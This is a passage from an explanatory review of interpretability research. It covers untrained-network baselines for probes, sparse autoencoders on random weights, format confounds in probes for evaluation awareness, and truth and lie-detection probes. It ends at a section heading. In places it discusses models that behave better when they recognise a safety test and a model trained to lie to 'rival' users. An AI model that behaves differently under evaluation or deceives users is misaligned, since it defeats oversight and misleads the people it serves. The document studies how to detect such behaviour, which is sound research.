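| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last column, which is a proxy for the transfer test, the probe was trained on points near the centre of the square and tested on points further out.

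A probe cannot distinguish these networks, because even the untrained one already reached a forward R² of about 1 with around 100 units. Reverse R² separates all three, but spectral concentration and transfer separate them less well at this size than in narrower networks. With 64 units, the untrained network had a spectral concentration of only 0.31. Wide random networks can therefore come fairly close to passing the spectral concentration and transfer tests as well.

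Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, probably matters because the output layer needs large weights to recover coordinates that lie along a direction with little variance. The penalty therefore favours representations in which the coordinates have more variance. With weight decay, two directions ended up carrying 99.6% of the variance, compared with 25% in the untrained network. But the network trained without weight decay solved the task equally well, so training a network to report some properties does not by itself make them its main axes of variance.

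### DINOv3 and its untrained copy

Nobody knows all the properties behind an ordinary photograph, so to test real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a collection of computer-drawn scenes. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and a program draws it from a list of numbers that includes their positions. The program can draw the same layout in an underwater or Wild West style, and the collection has 10,000 images in each. The probes predict twelve position coordinates.

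The main encoder in the study was DINOv3-B/16, an image model from Meta that learned from images without labels and represents each one as 768 numbers. The results for the trained model and an untrained copy were:

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling (underwater style) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
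| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation after transfer to the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Training clearly made a difference on every measure, but the trained model is still far from a linear world model of the positions, which explain about a third of the variance they could. Larger DINOv3 models were further from a linear world model, even though the positions could be decoded from them more accurately. From the smallest to the largest of three models, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 and reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. A low reverse R² is not a defect, because a general-purpose encoder should represent much besides the positions of six figures.

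The first two rows of the table show how much the untrained baseline depends on the probe's settings. Kutluozen and colleagues used ridge regression, which keeps a linear probe's weights small by adding α times the sum of their squares to the error. Representations from untrained networks had 14 to 29 times less variance than those from trained ones. A probe therefore needs larger weights to produce the same output, and a fixed α acts like a penalty that is 14 to 29 times stronger. When they tuned α separately for each network, the untrained score doubled and the trained one hardly changed. With the fixed penalty, more than half of the apparent benefit of training came from the α setting.

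The remaining gap is largest for small objects. With the fixed penalty, the untrained network had an R² of 0.41 for the positions of people and 0.17 for those of animals, compared with 0.89 and 0.87 for the trained one. An earlier test with drawings of a single smiley face gave a similar result. The untrained network matched the trained one on the face's position, size and skin colour, with an R² above 0.85. For the shape and spacing of the eyes and mouth, and for eye colour, its R² was at most 0.23, while the trained network's was between 0.67 and 0.99. An average over many properties can hide these differences, so it helps to compare the networks one property at a time.

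Raw pixels are another sensible baseline for an image encoder. Kutluozen and colleagues ran the same analysis on the images themselves, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A linear probe on the pixels predicted the positions with an R² of 0.995, better than on DINOv3. Reverse R² was 0.17, nearly the same as DINOv3's average of 0.19 over both styles, and the pixels' share of their ceiling was higher, at 0.42 against 0.31. Averaging DINOv3's vectors for the image patches, instead of using its summary vector, raised its reverse R² to 0.28 and its share of the ceiling to 0.47.

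A linear probe can already read the positions from the pixels, so they do not count as learned by the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. An untrained DINOv3 loses much of this simple relation between pixels and positions, while a trained one keeps or restores it. The comparison with random weights therefore shows an effect of training, but it is not evidence that DINOv3 computes positions that were hard to read from its input.

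Some architectures preserve this relation even without training. ResNet-50, an older type of image network, had a forward R² of 0.95 with random weights and 0.93 with trained ones. Its untrained version also transferred better between the two styles, with a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.27 for the trained version. Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their main counts because one of its components normally collects statistics during training, and there is no neutral way to set those statistics in an untrained copy. But CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, also transferred nearly as well without training (0.31) as with it (0.34). Across encoders, transfer separates trained from untrained networks less reliably than reverse R² does, although Kutluozen and colleagues call it the strongest sign of learned structure in DINOv3.

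Random networks also differ from one another, so the score from a single untrained copy can be unusually high or low. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on the language model BERT with probes on 100 randomly re-initialised copies, and treats the gain over those copies as the quantity of interest. This gives a statistical test, but a significant gain can still be small. In an experiment on how linearly a model represents space, trained layers did only slightly better than random ones, even though the last layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline.

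### When the untrained network scores higher

On three standard collections that show a single object against a plain background, the untrained DINOv3 had a higher reverse R² than the trained one. On CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as smiling, the trained model was ahead again:

| Data | Forward R², trained / untrained | Reverse R², trained / untrained | Share of the ceiling, trained / untrained |
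|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |

The simplicity of the images explains most of this. In 3D Shapes, a few properties such as colour and size determine most of what differs between pictures, and reverse R² is 0.84 on the raw pixels. An untrained network whose representations stay close to its input therefore also scores high. On dSprites, the untrained DINOv3's representations varied along little more than one direction, and most of that variation followed the properties. A high reverse R² doesn't prove that a network has learned anything, so it needs an untrained baseline as much as forward R² does.

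The result also depends on how the researcher codes the properties as numbers. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, the untrained network scored 0.56 higher than the trained one when Kutluozen and colleagues coded cyclic properties as a sine and a cosine. When they coded every property as a plain index, the trained network scored 0.08 higher. The change in coding reversed which network scored higher in two of six pairs of encoder and data set. The researchers conclude that reverse R² should not be used as a general score of encoder quality.

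A colour wheel shows why the coding matters. Suppose a network represents hue perfectly, as a position on a ring, and represents nothing else. A straight-line prediction from hue explains only about 30% of the ring's variance if the researcher codes hue as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, but all of it if she uses the sine and cosine of that angle.

Kutluozen and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. Low scores rule out only one strict kind of structure, a linear world model of the chosen properties. A network will also score low if it stores a property faithfully along a curve, stores it in a direction with little variance, or packs many rarely active features into overlapping directions. High scores do not establish a linear world model either. For rare or overlapping features, the researchers suggest transfer tests or sparse autoencoders, but sparse autoencoders have had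 the same problem with random networks.

### Sparse autoencoders on random weights

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's representation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for one concept. They often grade a feature by having a language model describe what activates it, then checking whether the description predicts when else it activates.

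Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe and test them. In many settings, the AUROC of these tests was similar for trained and random models. The gap was wider in the small models and narrow in the largest.

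For comparison, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a fresh random vector for every occurrence of every word, and the score fell almost to chance. This suggests that a feature can score well as long as each word has a consistent vector, and random weights preserve that consistency. The random tags in the previous section were learnable for the same reason.

The features of trained and random models differed more than their scores did. In random models, most features responded to only one or a few words, such as "trainers" or "papers", which made them easy to describe. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues measured this range with the entropy of each feature's activity across words, which did distinguish trained models from random ones. They claim only that the average score fails to show this difference, not that sparse autoencoders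 find nothing more in trained models.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes another difference between trained and untrained networks. Features from an untrained GPT-2 also got high description scores, but they did not reappear when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. Checking whether a feature recurs therefore adds information that the description score lacks.

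Tests with labelled concepts separate trained from random models more clearly. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, compares a trained Pythia model of one billion parameters with its untrained version. The tasks include recognising the language of a text, the programming language of some code and the profession in a biography. Probes on the model's own representations, without an autoencoder, were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the untrained one, so training added only 10 points. The probes used vectors averaged over all the words of a text. In an untrained model, such an average probably works much like a count of how often each word appears, which is enough for many of these tasks.

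The trained and random models differed more in their autoencoders than in probes on the full representation. The trained model's autoencoders did much better when a probe could use only a few features, but only slightly better on descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such comparisons, because they designed their benchmarks to compare autoencoders on a single model. The random model scored higher on one benchmark that measures changes in probe accuracy, possibly because its probes were less accurate to begin with.

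A different baseline keeps the language model trained and randomises part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed either the dictionary of directions or the weights that decide when a feature is active at random values. In a third version, they let the directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. On Gemma-2-2B, the best of these restricted autoencoders came close to a fully trained one:

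| Measure | Best restricted version | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probe accuracy with one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts by changing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" full training, which is a little too strong. The probing and editing figures in the table come from different restricted versions, so no single baseline did this well on everything. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for rebuilding, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The version with movable directions is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a direction learned in training. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which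 reduces that share to less than 10%, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and single-feature probing from 0.66 to 0.64. Both scores stayed close to their earlier values, so the criticism of the benchmarks still holds. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

Other measures do better, and comparison with a random baseline can show which ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) applied several scores to trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. Some scores hardly changed across the three, and one was better for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Only the paper's own matching scores and one other measure clearly separated the trained autoencoders from both the untrained one and the random activations.

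*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a feature search that passed such a check. The search looks for features directly in a language model's representation, without training an autoencoder, and counts a feature as found if its score reaches 0.75. In three models, the average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 with trained weights and 0.60 to 0.68 with random ones. Of 175 candidate features, the search found none in two of the random models and 11 in the third. The random models still scored well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because words with similar input vectors still have similar vectors after passing through random layers.

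## Can a probe read the format of the data instead of the property?

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows whether training raised a probe's score, but not which feature of the data the probe uses. Researchers usually train a probe on two groups of examples, one with the property and one without it. If the groups come from different sources, they also differ in topic, length, layout and style. Trained networks represent these features too, so a probe can score far higher on the trained network than on the untrained one without using the property.

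### How the layout takes over

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes test questions from everyday requests, but all her test questions are multiple-choice and all her everyday requests are free text. The multiple-choice format shifts the model's representation by *a* along one direction, and free text shifts it by −*a*. Being a test question shifts it by *b* along a second, perpendicular direction, and being an everyday request shifts it by −*b*. Every test question then lies at (*a*, *b*) and every everyday request at (−*a*, −*b*).

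Many linear probes separate these two points perfectly, including one that uses only the layout and one that uses only the context. The labels give no reason to prefer either. But researchers usually penalise large weights, which favours the shortest weight vector that achieves a given separation. That vector points along (*a*, *b*), so up to a constant factor the probe computes

output = a × (shift from layout) + b × (shift from context)

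With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, a multiple-choice test question scores 9 + 1 = 10 and a free-text everyday request scores −10. An everyday request in a multiple-choice layout scores 9 − 1 = 8, so the probe classifies it as a test question. A test question in free text scores −8, so the probe classifies it as an everyday request. When layout and context indicate different labels, the probe's output matches the layout, even though the representation also contains the context.

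Testing the probe on held-out examples from the same two sources cannot show whether it reads the format instead of the property, because format and property are paired the same way in those examples. The animals photographed in meadows posed the same problem.

### Everyday requests in the form of exam questions

A language model that can tell an evaluation from ordinary use might behave better in safety tests than with real users. Several research groups have looked for this ability, called evaluation awareness, by training linear probes to separate benchmark prompts from ordinary chat messages. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether such probes detect that a prompt is an evaluation or only that it is formatted like a benchmark.

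In the usual training data, the evaluations are rigidly formatted questions from benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, and the everyday requests are free-text messages that people sent to ChatGPT. Devbunova added the two missing combinations. For everyday requests in benchmark format, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote suitable messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without mentioning a test. For evaluations in free text, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning.

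Length was another possible cue, since the typical benchmark question had 248 characters and the typical message 113. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of messages from each band, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. Some rewritten requests contained answers DeepSeek-V3 had filled in. Removing these raised the share the probe flagged as evaluation from between 55% and 70% to about 94%, so the leaked answers had made the effect look smaller.

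Devbunova trained one probe on the usual contrast and another on all four groups, using representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 24, the probes flagged these shares of prompts as evaluation:

| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual opening lines | Everyday requests | Everyday requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
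| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe's predictions matched the format in almost every case, and the results at other layers were nearly the same. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the messages in academic language but left them as free text, the probe flagged almost none of them, so a formal tone alone rarely caused false positives.

Training on all four groups should help because the format no longer predicts the label. In the example with *a* and *b*, each class now has as many prompts with a layout shift of *a* as with −*a*, so the layout cancels out and the best weight vector points along the context direction alone. Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned to recognise the evaluation context.

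The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. The second probe's test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so the probe could have learned that short lines of dialogue count as evaluation and that text in DeepSeek's style does not. The MuTual lines are also a doubtful example of an evaluation, because the first line of a dialogue has little to mark it as a test without the question that follows. When Devbunova tried both probes on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, neither flagged any of them as evaluations. This result is not conclusive, because real users might also send harmful requests like these, but it provides no evidence that the second probe recognises evaluations from new sources. The study also covers only one language model.

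### Matched wording and rewritten prompts

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused this design in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They gave Devbunova's prompts to language models and asked the models themselves to identify the evaluations. The best of 32 model runs had an AUROC of 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models correctly labelled benchmark questions as evaluations, but they gave the same label to nearly all the rewritten everyday requests. The models' own answers therefore depended on format in much the same way as Devbunova's first probe did.

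Probes did somewhat better on the same prompts. Nayan and colleagues built them from separate pairs of contrasting prompts and tested them on ten Gemma models. The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75 at the best layer, but the average over all layers was only between 0.46 and 0.60. Picking the best of several dozen layers will raise the score even if none of them holds any information.

Nayan and colleagues also trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. The rewriting lowered the model's accuracy from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. They infer that the representation of evaluation does not depend on format. This control is too weak to show that, because each rewrite added the same text to every prompt, such as an instruction to answer in a certain format or an announcement of a test. Any difference in format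 between the two groups of prompts that the probe distinguishes therefore remained.

The prompts in that experiment differ in format. They come from a set of 400 that uses synthetic multiple-choice questions to represent testing and real user requests to represent deployment. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that surface form is largely enough to separate the two groups. A direction built to contain no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of earlier published scores.

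Noël's main experiment tested a stricter way of building probes, in which the two training groups contain the same tasks and differ only in whether the surrounding text announces an evaluation or suggests ordinary use. The probe's direction is the difference between the two groups' average representations. Noël wrote six texts of each kind, paired them in every combination to get 36 directions, and scored each direction on the 400 prompts.

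Matching the tasks removed their content as a confound, but the result still depended on the wording of the announcements. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between a model's size and its score was +0.94 with one pair of announcements and −0.82 with another, although both pairs used the same evaluation announcement. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of evaluation, and Noël could reproduce either result by choosing the wording. Directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37.

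More test prompts would not solve this problem. Noël estimated how reliably the scores rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reliability was 0.018 with a single pair of announcements. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited pairs would raise it to 0.541. Researchers use the same subtraction method to find directions for truth and refusal, so relying on a single wording is risky there too.

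Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, also built their probe from matched prompts, using 16 pairs with phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In six models, the probe separated ordinary chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The researchers acknowledge that these test sets still differ in topic, style and length, but consider it unlikely that the probe uses such features, because its training pairs did not differ in them. They also compared the probe with random directions. This control rules out that any direction would work, but a direction for question style would pass it too. The test data therefore has to be matched as well as the training data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which examines a model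 with planted evaluation awareness, goes further by matching its negative examples for length and format and keeping all material from one prompt on the same side of the split.

### Essays from an unfamiliar corpus

If a probe relies on features of its sources, its score should drop on data from a new source. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) tested this with 6,049 essays by language learners, drawn from nine collections in seven languages. Each essay had a rating on the European scale from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-native speakers. The study trained linear and nonlinear probes on seven embedding models to predict the rating.

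In these collections, a probe can narrow down an essay's rating from its language or topic, without using the quality of the writing. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 are rated A2 or B1. In one of the English collections, all 488 essays answer the same question, and only one is rated below B1.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan scored the probes with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a prediction by the square of its distance from the true level:

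kappa = 1 − (total squared error) / (total expected if predictions and ratings were paired at random)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The probes averaged 0.587 on held-out essays from collections used in training, but 0.379 on essays from a collection left out of training entirely.

Part of this drop comes from differences in how the essays in each collection were rated. Some collections used a panel of raters, and one used the level of the course the student attended. A baseline that uses only essay, sentence and word length also did worse on an unfamiliar collection, falling from 0.446 to 0.336. But the probes fell further, and their lead over this baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of what the embeddings seemed to add did not carry over.

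Held-out scores on familiar collections were also a poor guide to which probe would work best on unfamiliar ones. A nonlinear probe on an embedding model with 8 billion parameters scored highest on familiar collections, at 0.740, but scored 0.473 on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe on a much smaller model scored 0.640 on familiar collections and had the highest score on unfamiliar ones, at 0.520.

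### A baseline that sees only the text

Essay length is a simple baseline, and a stricter one is the best classifier a researcher can build from the surface differences between the two groups. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, applied this idea to benchmark contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data. Contamination probes are meant to separate texts the model has seen from texts it has not, on the assumption that seen texts leave a trace in the representation.

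A common test set, WikiMIA, contains Wikipedia passages about events before and after the model's training data ends. The two groups differ in age as well as familiarity, and therefore in topic and vocabulary. Braun's baseline combined character sequences, length and punctuation statistics, averaged input word vectors, and the probabilities that a different language model assigned to the text. It used none of the tested model's processing, yet it told the two groups apart with about 86% accuracy. On better-matched texts, drawn from the training and validation parts of the same collection, its accuracy was between 49% and 52%.

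An earlier activation probe had an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA, but only 0.540 and 0.519 on models whose developers had deliberately added benchmark questions to the training data once or twice. In that test, the questions the models had and had not been trained on came from the same benchmarks, so the probe could not use their age to tell them apart.

Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can overstate contamination when the baseline is weak. Braun checked this on simulated data without any contamination, using a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. It did so in 3% of cases with 96 baseline features and in 99% with 1,200. The larger set separated the groups equally well in principle, but a classifier with more weights to learn needs more examples. The baseline's accuracy therefore fell from 65% to 57%, which made the probe look better by comparison. A researcher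 who adds many features to be thorough may weaken the baseline in the same way.

Braun instead looked at how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, since subtracting a constant baseline does not change the shape of that curve. Surface differences also produce their own curve, which Braun estimated by splitting unseen texts into two groups that differ on the surface, and then subtracted. The probe read each question before the answer appeared, because otherwise it could have detected whether the model knew the answer.

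The cleanest comparison used a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had added a random half of a benchmark's test questions to its training data, either 7 or 50 times. Random assignment leaves no systematic surface difference, and Braun's text baseline scored only 51%. One of four tests initially suggested contamination (p = 0.0075), but that test was on the version trained on the questions 7 times, not 50. The p-value rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for uncertainty in the estimated surface curve. None of the study's well-matched comparisons detected contamination. Models may still have a representation of familiarity that was too weak for the test to detect.

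### Four checks in order

These cases suggest first matching the groups, then crossing the property with the likely cues, comparing the probe with a text-only classifier, and finally testing it where cue and property disagree. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, did a version of all four and found a probe that uses more than surface cues. They asked whether a language model, before it starts to answer, represents what a request requires. Their probes predicted whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking.

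Matching the two groups of examples comes first because later analysis cannot fully repair a bad comparison. In one set of 1,600 training requests, half came from groups of eight that shared a scenario, so their topic did not reveal the label. Unless researchers can assign examples to the two groups at random, matching removes only the cues they have thought of.

If a researcher cannot hold a cue constant, she can cross it with the property being probed. The eight requests in each scenario covered every combination of the three properties, so a probe for one property could not succeed by detecting another. But each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups, and some combinations rarely occur in practice. Conversational evaluations are one such combination, so Devbunova had to fill that group with a substitute.

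A comparison with text-only classifiers shows how much of the probes' success simpler cues in the text could still explain after the first two steps. Choo and colleagues trained classifiers on word counts, on character sequences and on sentence embeddings from a separate model. On 920 new requests, these classifiers got all three properties right in 83% to 86% of cases, while probes on four language models did so in 92.5% to 94.8%. Guessing would give 12.5%, so most of the probes' gain over guessing could be matched by much simpler methods. Pimentel and colleagues argued that a representation adds no information to the text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could match any probe. Beating a text-only baseline therefore rules out only the cues that this baseline can use.

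For the last check, Choo and colleagues used 220 requests whose wording points to the wrong answer. One describes a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests looking up live stock levels, but the answer is in the request. The text-only classifiers got all three properties right for 36% to 39% of these requests, and the probes for 58% to 62%. The probes' lead over the best text-only classifier grew from 7–9 percentage points on the ordinary requests to 20–24 on the misleading ones, which is hard to explain if both rely on the same cues. Misleading wording still caused errors. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for outside information was wrong on 27% of the requests designed to mislead it, and the probe for processing on 33%. Language models also wrote and screened these requests, so the requests may not cover the cues that matter in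 real use.

Researchers can also train a probe on data in which the cue and the property disagree. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, probed 25 language models for grammaticality. Language models usually assign higher probability to grammatical sentences, so a probe might detect only that probability. Li and Kim reversed this relationship by training probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would then do no better than chance on ordinary sentences, and probably worse. The largest drop in average accuracy for any model was 3.19 percentage points.

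Li and Kim also probed the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where the two versions of the sentence may already differ, and found no signal. Probes trained on one kind of grammatical error succeeded on other grammatical test sets in 56% of cases, and on sets that contrast properties such as plausibility or truth in 11% of cases. Li and Kim conclude that the direction they found mainly tracks grammar, mixed with a weaker signal for how acceptable a sentence is overall.

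## Do truth probes detect truth or something that accompanies it?

A truth probe uses a language model's representation of a statement to predict whether the statement is true. It is trained on labelled statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false), and it usually reads the representation of the last word. Lie detectors apply such probes to the model's own answers to try to catch those that the model represents as false.

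Matching or crossing the examples removes many format cues, but other features that correlate with truth are much harder to remove. True sentences are usually more probable than false ones, and most people agree with them. Developers train models to be honest, so a true answer usually complies with the model's instructions. The model, when prompted, will usually label the true answer correct. A probe that detects any one of these features will score well on ordinary data.

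What a probe should detect also depends on its purpose. A probe meant to catch a model's mistakes has to detect truth. Catching the model's lies requires detecting what the model takes to be true, which differs from the truth whenever the model is mistaken.

### Consistency instead of labels

Human labels contain human errors, and a probe trained on them may learn those errors too. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by training a probe without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It runs both through the model and subtracts from each representation the average for its answer, which removes the difference between the words "yes" and "no" themselves. A linear probe then gives each text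 a probability of being true, *p⁺* for the "yes" text and *p⁻* for the "no" text. Training minimises the average over all questions of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to every statement.

Averaged over five models and ten data sets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to have found knowledge that did not depend on what the model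 would answer.

The argument for CCS was that few features other than truth would give a low loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can give zero loss. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and take a probe with *p⁺ = h* and *p⁻ = 1 − h*. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. A second theorem extends the result to imperfect probes. For any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, another probe sorts them that way with the same loss, after a small correction to the loss formula.

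The theorems don't show that a linear probe can express such a feature, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the sentiment of the review fell to 50%, and many CCS probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included a randomly assigned opinion of hers about the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment.

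Two standard methods that do not use the consistency loss, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, behaved much the same way. This suggests that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent in the pairs of texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by clustering the representations and then normalising away the unwanted prominent features. This can remove a distractor such as the word "banana", but it does not guarantee that the most prominent remaining feature is knowledge.

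### Probes that fail on "not"

Training a probe with labels does not solve the problem either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used Meta's LLaMA 30B to rebuild a nonlinear truth probe that Azaria and Mitchell had published earlier that year. They trained it on statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, then tested it on a topic left out of training. When that topic was scientific facts, the probe was 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer.

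Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is lower than the 50% expected from guessing but higher than the 18% or so expected from a probe that ignored the word "not". Such a probe would now be wrong wherever it had been right before. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some other feature that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences.

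In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) identified a candidate for that feature, a direction that reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes this direction with a general truth direction. Training on both affirmative and negated statements separates the two, and the resulting classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements.

### When two targets have the same labels

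Negation shows that two features can coincide throughout the training data and come apart elsewhere. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied an exact case of this with a simple game. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who introduces himself as an ally or a rival then asks for it. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for telling an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. There are four kinds of trial:

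| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer | Do the two labels agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | No |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | No |

Researchers often train truth probes on a model that is behaving honestly, which here means training only on ally trials. The true bit and the prescribed answer are equal on those trials, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" have identical training data and end up with identical weights. Adding more ally trials or testing on held-out ones cannot distinguish the two interpretations, because both predict the same result on every ally trial. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

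The rival trials can decide between the two readings because the readings predict opposite rankings on those trials. The labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are always opposite there, so if the probe's AUROC for truth is *a*, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − *a*.

In the main experiment, Gemma-2-9B learned to lie on every rival trial. At the last layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000 for truth on the same representations, so the true bit was still decodable. The first probe's low score for truth therefore doesn't, on its own, show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, so comparing the two probes doesn't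 isolate the effect of separating the labels.

The labels alone do not determine which target a probe will follow. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Small changes in the prompt can also affect what a probe follows. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each. These probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single fixed probe trained on one reference wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986.

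The game is easier than real lie detection because the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe on Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance there up to layer 16 before rising to 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, but the models in this version lied to rivals only some of the time. Training a mixed probe also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which are unavailable if nobody has yet caught it lying.

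Human agreement is even harder to separate from truth. Labels record what people believe is true, so barring clerical errors, they match both truth and human opinion on every example. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, acknowledge that their probes probably capture the overlap between the two. Separating them would require questions that most people, including the labelers, get wrong at the time of labeling and whose correct answers are discovered later.

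### Setting the companions against truth

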